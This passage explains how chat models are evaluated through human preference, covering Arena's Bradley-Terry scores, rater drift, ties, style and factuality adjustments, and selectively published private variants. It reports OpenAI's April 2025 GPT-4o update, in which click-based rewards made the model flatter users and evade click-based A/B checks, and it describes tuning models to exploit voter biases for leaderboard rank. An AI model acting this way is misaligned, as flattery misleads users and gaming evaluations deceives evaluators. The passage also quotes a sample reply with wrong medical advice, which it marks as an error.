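Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, but the public data contain no prompt text, only labels for features such as language and difficulty. These labels could miss a gradual change in what people ask. Following identical prompts over time would be the best check. The closest available group, prompts that recurred often, showed a rise of 1.61 points a month, but it had too few votes to distinguish that rise from no change.

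A company can also change a fixed model's responses by giving it new hidden instructions or a different length limit. Chen and colleagues checked for this by looking at response length, which stayed stable for only 8 of the 40 models they examined. Responses from Llama 3 70B grew longer by 5.9% a month although its weights were fixed, so either its settings or the prompts it received must have changed. Such changes may explain part of the overall trend, since the rise was slower among models with stable lengths, but these models also covered different months.

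The voting page changed 56 times during the study, including 11 major changes. The share of "both are bad" votes jumped no more around the major changes than around comparison dates. The biggest jump came in the final week, when traffic suddenly increased. Without that week, the share rose by 1.56 points a month overall.

The strongest evidence that people became harsher comes from following the same voters over time. Chen and colleagues found that the verdicts of 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Comparing verdicts from the same voter on the same pair is even closer, but that comparison uses only 11,642 votes. Arena identifies voters by network address, so some of them may be several people sharing a connection.

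Later newcomers were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote. They hadn't learned this from voting on Arena, so they may have become used to better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next, which suggests that standards change gradually. But the average strength of Arena's models rose at an almost constant rate over the period, so the data can't separate the effect of stronger models from that of anything else that grew steadily. The data also can't show whether people were demanding more or just getting better at spotting errors.

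### Using unchanged models as a reference

If raters' standards rise for all models at once, evaluators can measure the rise on unchanged models and subtract it. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes for a company's model rises from 16% in January to 24% in June. If the share also rises by 8 points for pairs of unchanged models, there is no sign that the company's model got worse. If it rises by only 3 points for those pairs, higher standards don't account for the other 5 points.

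Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated the monthly changes using only pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted them. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise.

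This correction removes any change that affects all models equally, whatever caused it. If everyone started asking harder questions, it would remove much of that effect too. That makes it useful for monitoring a model, but its success doesn't prove that the voters caused the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that having people repeatedly rate the same saved prompts and responses would be a stricter check, because the questions couldn't change.

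Evaluators may not always want to correct for the drift. If people now need more from a chat model than they did in 2023, the uncorrected ratings are a better guide to whether they are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures. They also warn developers against mixing old and new ratings in training data, since raters in 2024 would have been more likely to reject a response that passed in 2023. Their data end in August 2024, so it isn't clear whether standards have kept rising at that rate.

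### Grading models like employees

Arena's voters decide for themselves what counts as bad. Raters can instead use an existing standard, such as the one an employer applies to its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress. People graded the work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

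Epoch AI expanded the project from a smaller trial. Epoch's *how close is ai to taking my job* describes how, in that trial, a researcher gave AI agents some of his own regular tasks and judged the results himself. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of the expanded project, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each of six models got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

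In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria a model meets may also be the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the model can do 65% of the job.

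A reader could give a report credit for a clear conclusion without realizing that the conclusion was wrong. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its report then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

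With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score will understate how much the models have improved.

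## Pairwise preference and the Bradley-Terry score

Two raters can score responses differently and still agree on which is better. A strict parent might give the brief fever response a 2 and the fuller one a 3, while a lenient parent gives them a 4 and a 5. Both parents prefer the fuller response, and a pairwise preference records only that choice. Arena, the best-known public ranking of chat models, turns millions of such choices into one score per model.

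### Why comparisons are steadier than scores

Suppose a rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = quality of the response + leniency of the rater + random error

When two people each rate one response, the gap between their ratings partly reflects the difference in their leniency. That difference cancels out when one person compares both responses. Suppose leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point, random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one response is really half a point better. If both are normally distributed, two separate raters would score the better response higher about 62% of the time, while one rater comparing both would prefer it about 76% of the time.

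Shifts in standards cancel in the same way, which helps explain why Arena's ranking stayed steadier than its share of "both are bad" votes.

Most of this gain comes from having the same person see both responses, so asking that person to score each one would capture much of it too. With a comparison, the rater also doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but the result doesn't show how much better the chosen response was.

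### An Arena battle

An Arena visitor compares two anonymous models' responses to a prompt and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. In *How It Works*, Arena tells voters to choose the answer that best fits their needs, so a vote can reflect accuracy, tone, length or anything else the voter cares about. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking, and the site draws new models after each vote, even within the same chat.

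Arena filters the votes before it calculates scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes removing conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, most copies of very common prompts, and votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Since May 2026, the rankings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles partway through. In these votes, Arena found a bias toward the response on the left and another toward models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. It now removes both biases by estimating them along with the scores.

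The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, took the name Arena in 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

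### The Bradley-Terry model

With 427 models there are more than 90,000 possible pairs, and many of them rarely or never meet. The Bradley-Terry model fills in the gaps by giving each model i a single score sᵢ and assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An equivalent form uses strengths, γᵢ = e^sᵢ, so that P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). A model with twice the strength of another has a two-in-three chance of beating it.

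If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the log-likelihood of all the votes is

log L = Σ wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j),

summed over every ordered pair. The fitted scores are the ones that maximize it. At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins, given its opponents, equals the number it actually won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe a simple way to get there that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. Start with every strength at 1, then repeatedly replace each one with

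wins / Σ [battles against opponent j / (own strength + strength of j)].

Here is an example with three models and 100 votes for each pair:

| Pair | Votes | Share won by the first-named model | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60–40 | 60% | 62.1% |
| B and C | 60–40 | 60% | 62.1% |
| A and C | 75–25 | 75% | 72.9% |

Model A has 135 wins, B has 100 and C has 65. In the first round, A's strength becomes 135 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.35, B's stays at 1, and C's falls to 0.65. Only ratios matter, so the strengths can be rescaled after each round to keep B at 1. The second round gives 1.50, 1 and 0.61, and the strengths converge to 1.64, 1 and 0.61. Taking the natural logarithms of these strengths gives scores of 0.494, 0 and −0.494.

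The predictions don't quite match the votes because no three scores could match them all. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. These voters chose A over C 75% of the time, so the fitted scores are a compromise among the three results.

A finite solution doesn't always exist. If C had lost every vote, lowering its score would always raise the likelihood, so no finite score would maximize it. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for a finite solution: however the models are split into two groups, some model in each group must have won a vote against one in the other. When the votes don't meet this condition, adding a small penalty for extreme scores keeps the scores finite.

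### What 100 points means

Leaderboards usually stretch the scores to resemble Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They multiply each score by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, and add a constant. With a constant of 1,000, models A, B and C get 1,086, 1,000 and 914. The win probability becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap in points / 400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, because 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64. The expected win rate rises to 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400.

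On Arena's November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon follows with 1,520. Taken at face value, that 7-point gap means a 51% win rate. Even the model in fifteenth place, at 1,493, would win about 45% of its battles with the leader. (Arena also adjusts these scores for length and formatting, so the actual vote shares may differ.)

Elo ratings, used in chess, change after every game by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that these ratings never settle, although they can track a player whose strength changes. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once gives a stable result, which suits language models that don't change.

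### Ties

The basic model doesn't account for ties, but they make up more than a third of Arena votes. How an evaluator handles them can change the scores a lot. Suppose that in 100 votes A wins 45, B wins 15 and 40 are ties. If the evaluator drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes and leads by 191 points. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, as Arena has counted them, A's win rate is 65% and it leads by 108 points.

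Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is i's score minus j's, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are proportional to e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν, and the evaluator estimates ν from the votes. Unlike the half-win rule, this separates how often voters see no difference from which language model they choose when they do see one.

### How certain the ranks are

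Smaller gaps between two models' scores take more votes to establish. If two models are compared only with each other and the true gap is 100 points, about 100 votes, not counting ties, give an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the gap will exclude zero. For a gap of 7 points, the same chance requires about 19,000 votes.

Arena used to compute its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the votes, with repeats allowed, and refitting the scores to each one. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. It now shows a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. For example, if three models have intervals of 1,519 to 1,535, 1,512 to 1,528 and 1,490 to 1,506, the top two could each be first or second, but the last can only be third.

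These intervals account for random variation in which votes were collected, but not for the possibility that Arena's visitors have different preferences than a company's customers, or that a single score is the wrong way to describe a model.

### Which models meet

Unless the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, how often each pair is compared affects the scores themselves and not just their precision. Suppose the site had collected 1,000 votes between A and C instead of 100, with A still winning 75%. That pair would carry more weight in the fit, and A's lead over B would grow from 86 points to 94, even though the votes between A and B were unchanged.

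Arena has chosen pairs partly based on earlier votes, and older models have had more time to collect votes. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to the kinds of battles that appear more often. In the example, weighting the three pairs equally would bring the lead back to 86 points. This weighting also widens the confidence intervals, because the rarer battles count for more.

### Testing one score per model

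Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption of one score per model on 1.8 million Arena votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that it would fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. They sorted the pairs by family before looking at any votes, and fitted

log-odds that i beats j = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ),

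with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models. If k is above 1, votes between related models are more one-sided than their scores imply.

| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

Based on their results against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that had a clear winner. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 73 and 105 points, respectively.

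The same pattern appeared when the team, without fitting any scores, compared direct results with results against shared opponents. It also appeared in a smaller set of votes from 2025, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though that evidence is weaker. The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, shrinks the original multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

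Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard. The largest score change was 8 points, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. At k = 1.37, the correction raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Bakshi and colleagues' simulations suggest that the company would do better to collect direct votes between the two versions. About 260 votes would typically give the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents would leave an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many the company collected.

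### Why near-copies get clearer verdicts

Economists and psychologists have known about this problem since the 1960s. In Gérard Debreu's example, a person chooses between recordings of music. Two of the recordings are of the same piece and differ in only a few details, so most listeners may agree on which is better. Choosing between either of these and a recording of a different piece is a matter of taste.

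The brief and fuller fever responses differ in length, warmth and caution, so parents may split almost evenly between them. If parents instead compare the fuller response with a copy that leaves out the rash warning, nearly everyone who notices the difference will choose the original, even though the copy is only slightly worse overall.

A model from the psychologist Louis Thurstone puts this in numbers. It treats a voter's liking for each response as the model's score plus random variation with standard deviation σ. If the variation for i and j has correlation ρ, then

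P(i beats j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / (σ × √(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two responses share most of the features that voters like or dislike, ρ is high, the denominator is small, and even a small gap in score produces a lopsided vote. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions of one model.

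Similar wording went with more decisive votes in both datasets where Bakshi and colleagues could read the responses. Similar meaning was a weaker predictor. After accounting for wording, model-family labels added little to the prediction in the 2025 votes but still helped in the 2024 votes. The data also fit another explanation, that voters differ in how much they like traits shared by models in the same family.

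Choice theory also predicts that if travelers can take a car or a red bus, adding an identical blue bus will draw riders mostly from the red one. Arena shows only two responses at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues tested this by having four language models choose among three responses. When they pooled the prompts, adding a near-copy of a response took votes mostly from the original. Within individual prompts, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although two of the four models showed it clearly.

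### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes would have to be removed to change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the top two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. Refitting confirms that the changes the method finds are real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the top model.

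| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
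| Professional tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena sample, removing two votes replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top, and removing three changed the top five. The two votes were both losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have unusual influence because a vote affects a score in proportion to how unexpected the result was. A loss to an equal opponent puts a model 0.5 wins below expectation, while a loss in a battle it was expected to win 90% of the time puts it 0.9 below.

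This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which wide enough confidence intervals would also show. However, Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model was the sole leader even in the ranking based on confidence intervals, but no longer was after a small share of votes was removed.

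The MT-bench ranking was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MT-bench uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so larger gaps between them may be part of the reason. The Chatbot Arena sample is old and tiny compared with today's leaderboard, so two votes probably wouldn't be enough to change the ranking now. But a 7-point lead is still a weak reason to choose one model over another.

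### Preferences that go in circles

Bradley-Terry scores put all the models in one line, so they can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A group can produce a cycle even if each of its members is consistent. Imagine three parents choosing among the brief fever response, the fuller one and a checklist:

- One prefers the brief response, then the fuller one, then the checklist.
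- One prefers the fuller response, then the checklist, then the brief one.
- One prefers the checklist, then the brief response, then the fuller one.

The brief response beats the fuller one by two votes to one, the fuller one beats the checklist by two to one, and the checklist beats the brief response by two to one. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. If the checklist and the brief response were never compared, the scores would predict that the brief response wins 80% of the time, even though two out of three parents prefer the checklist.

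Fang and colleagues treat cycles as a basic limitation of Bradley-Terry and cite recent work that raises the same concern about reward models. In Arena's votes, though, cycles don't seem to matter much. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model that allows cycles, with four extra parameters for each chat model. It improved predictions of unseen votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of chat models it hadn't seen together. This test pools many kinds of prompts and voters, so there could still be cycles within a narrower group, such as parents asking about fevers.

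### Voters who want different things

Like an average rating, a win rate can hide strong disagreement, even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of voters are experienced parents, who choose the brief style of response 80% of the time. The other 40% are first-time parents, who choose it only 10% of the time. Overall, the brief style wins

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%

of the votes, a lead of about 14 points. Someone reading the leaderboard would conclude that the two styles are almost equally good, but nearly every parent has a clear favorite. If the site attracted more first-time parents, so that the groups were equal in size, the brief style would win only 45% and drop to second place.

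Statisticians can fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, with separate scores for each hidden group of voters:

P(i beats j) = Σ (share of group h) × P(i beats j in group h)

But the votes alone may not identify the groups. Fang and colleagues report that different mixtures can sometimes predict exactly the same votes. With two groups, at least five models, and votes on every pair of models, the votes determine the mixture except in rare cases. Asking voters about themselves is an easier way to identify the groups.

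Arena publishes separate rankings by prompt type, including one for medicine and healthcare and one for the 5.5% of prompts it classifies as expert-level. These help a clinic find models that do well on medical questions, but they still group together votes from an experienced parent and a first-time parent who type the same question.

### Whether either response was good

Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate. The votes therefore determine only the gaps between models, and someone has to choose a reference point for the scale. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. A score of 1,500 shows how a model compares with others, but no score marks the point where responses become safe or useful.

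If two models' responses both recommend giving a child aspirin, a parent can mark both as bad, but the Bradley-Terry fit counts her vote as a tie, just as it would if she had found both good.

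## Preference and quality: style, flattery, factual errors and selective testing

Suppose the parent of the feverish four-year-old mentions that her daughter also has chickenpox, and a chat model answers:

> You're doing a wonderful job, and she's lucky to have you. Please don't worry, because a temperature of 38.5°C is very common with chickenpox. Give her some children's ibuprofen to bring it down, then cuddle up together with her favorite film. You've got this!

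The parent may well feel better after reading this response and prefer it to a plainer one that gets the medicine right. But children with chickenpox shouldn't take ibuprofen, and nothing in the response would alert her to the mistake. She votes based on what she liked on reading, but she would be better served by the response she would have chosen if she had known how the advice would turn out.

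For some requests, preference and quality are nearly the same. If readers enjoy a poem about an optimistic goldfish, there is little more to say about its quality. But people who treat preference scores as a general measure of quality assume that voters can detect what matters in a response, that they vote on that basis, and that the models on the leaderboard are the ones people will go on to use. There is evidence against each of these assumptions.

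### Checking facts that voters miss

Song's crowd workers often missed factual errors that experts caught, and Arena's visitors have no obvious advantage over those workers. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena takes a random sample of battles, breaks each response into separate claims, and keeps only objective claims checkable on the web, which excludes opinions and the invented details of stories. A system of search agents (language models that look things up online) then estimates the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against claims it has already verified and averages them over each response.

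The response with the higher average wins the battle on facts, and a wider gap makes for a stronger win:

factual result for A = σ((average for A − average for B) / τ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO's loss, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Arena chooses τ so that these results vary as much as human votes do.

If only one response makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that response when they are false. If neither response makes any, the battle doesn't count toward the factual part. A model that only tells parents to ask a doctor can't lose on facts, so Arena relies on the human votes to penalize it.

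Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to both kinds of result by minimizing

(1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factual results + a small penalty for extreme scores.

The default weight w is 25%. Suppose there are only two models, and the warmer one wins 60% of the votes but averages 0.3 on facts. If each loss is an average over its own battles, the fitted win rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 52.5%, and the warmer model's lead shrinks from 70 points to 17. The models would tie at a weight of one-third, and the other model would lead at any higher weight. Choosing the weight therefore means judging how much accuracy matters compared with everything else voters like.

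Arena has labeled more than 2 million claims from two of its leaderboards, one for ordinary chat and one for models that can search the web:

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims labeled | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per response | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

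If errors were independent, a text response with five claims would contain at least one false claim about half the time. Errors probably cluster in some responses, so the real share is likely lower, but a voter on Arena will still come across false claims regularly.

Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores. Arena found that people generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, although its newer models had higher preference scores. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply as the weight on factuality increased.

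A weak correlation across models between factual accuracy and voter preference doesn't prove that voters overlook errors. They may notice an error and still prefer the response for other reasons. A model can also avoid all errors by saying nothing informative, which voters rightly dislike. A direct test of whether voters notice errors would measure how often they choose the less accurate of two otherwise similar responses.

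The factual result can also mislead because it is an average. Suppose a warm response makes ten claims and its only error is the dangerous advice about ibuprofen, while a brief response makes four claims and its only error is a harmless one about how long fevers last. The warm response scores higher on facts, 90% to 75%. A response also loses no points for leaving out the warning about a rash, since an omission isn't a false claim. Most people looking at the leaderboard won't see the factual ranking, because users have to select it in the filters, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains.

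### Separating style from substance

Voters who can spot what matters may still vote on something else, such as length or an attractive layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for this called style control. (LMSYS was the research group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time.) It adds four features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The model becomes

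log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where each z is a rescaled version of

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the four γ values along with the models' scores. It can separate the γ values from the scores because the same two models are compared many times with responses of varying length. If a model wins more often when its response is unusually long compared with its opponent's, the regression attributes those extra wins to length rather than to the model's score.

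Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good one beats it about 56% of the time, which is worth 43 points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Responses with lists tend to be longer, which explains much of the apparent appeal of lists.

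The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Many people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did so largely because of how it presented its responses.

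*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify the tone of each conversation. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the regression controlled for length, formatting and which models were competing, the coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length), and the emoji coefficient was practically zero. Cheerfulness itself therefore probably explains only part of the 64% win rate.

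### Whether good style is part of quality

One objection to style control is that presentation is part of what makes a response good. A parent checking for emergency signs at three in the morning can use a short list more easily than a dense paragraph. Tone can matter too. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that very negative responses beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, and suggest this is because some users ask the model to make fun of them. A model that does so wholeheartedly follows the request better than one that holds back.

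Arena accepts much of this. In explaining the factuality ranking, it says that formatting and prose are important in chat, and that its deeper worry is that a stylish response can hide errors. It presents fact-checking as a way to look for those errors directly instead of using style as a proxy.

Adjusting for length can also penalize useful content, as LMSYS acknowledged from the start. The fuller fever response is longer partly because it warns about asthma, rashes and seizures. If parents prefer it for those warnings, the regression will attribute some of their votes to length and lower the model's score, even though the model earned those votes. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make a response both longer and better. A randomized experiment could separate the effects of length and content, for instance by showing voters the same advice in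 plain and padded versions. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

An adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both responses had the same length and formatting. This is useful to a developer who plans to set the format or who suspects a rival model of padding its responses. Someone who will use the model without changing its style may learn more from the unadjusted score. The right adjustment can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena switched its web search leaderboard back to unadjusted scores by default because style affected votes on search responses differently than on other tasks.

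Developers who train language models on preference data can unintentionally give them the same preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models, which predict what people will choose, favor lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that exploiting this can raise a language model's leaderboard rank. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to introduce a significant bias.

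### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is harder to adjust for than length, because a program can't simply count it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

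The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how adding a reward can push a model toward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the click reward has a weight of 0.3, the honest response scores higher, 1.06 to 0.87. If the weight is 0.8, the flattering response scores higher, 1.32 to 1.16. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest response 0.4 points higher.

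Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from three sources that didn't agree. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

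OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this failure. They measured usage, side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward signal had trained the model to attract favorable clicks. A model that has learned to do this through flattery should be expected to do well on a test that counts those clicks. The testers were the only check that didn't depend on users being pleased or on someone having anticipated sycophancy.

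OpenAI published no figures from these tests and described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the clicks. It also said that users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with deception, personality and other behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

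Measuring long-term satisfaction should detect flattery that people tire of, or advice they come to regret. It would still miss some of the harm in the chickenpox example. If the child became sicker after taking ibuprofen, her mother might blame the chickenpox and remain grateful for the kind response.

### The Llama 4 entry

Even if voters judged quality perfectly, their votes would only be useful to people who use the model that was judged. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score of 1,417 on LMArena, as Arena was then called. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", which wasn't the model people could download.

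LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which contained long, heavily formatted responses with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder cautions that only a few points separate many models on the leaderboard, so the 30-place drop is less dramatic than it sounds. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, which suggests that length and formatting accounted for a small part of its advantage over the standard one. Adjusting for tone as well lowered its rank further, according to Chen, Chiang and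 colleagues.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million battles and 243 models and found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. The total was 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants in the same period. Companies could see how each variant scored and publish only the best.

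Testing several variants and publishing only the highest score inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose chance makes each variant's score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A company that tests one variant gets the right score on average. A company that tests two and publishes the higher score gets a result 10 points too low only if both scores were too low, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, its published score is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points too high. With ten variants, the published score is almost certain to be 10 points too high.

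Real errors are closer to a normal distribution. For a model facing well-measured opponents of equal strength, with no ties, the standard error of its score is about 347 / √votes. That comes to 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Multiplying it by the expected maximum of several standard normal draws gives the average inflation:

| Equal variants tested | Expected maximum | Inflation, 1,000 votes each | Inflation, 3,000 votes each |
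|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These are modest amounts, but only 7 points separated the top two models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

### The dispute over its size

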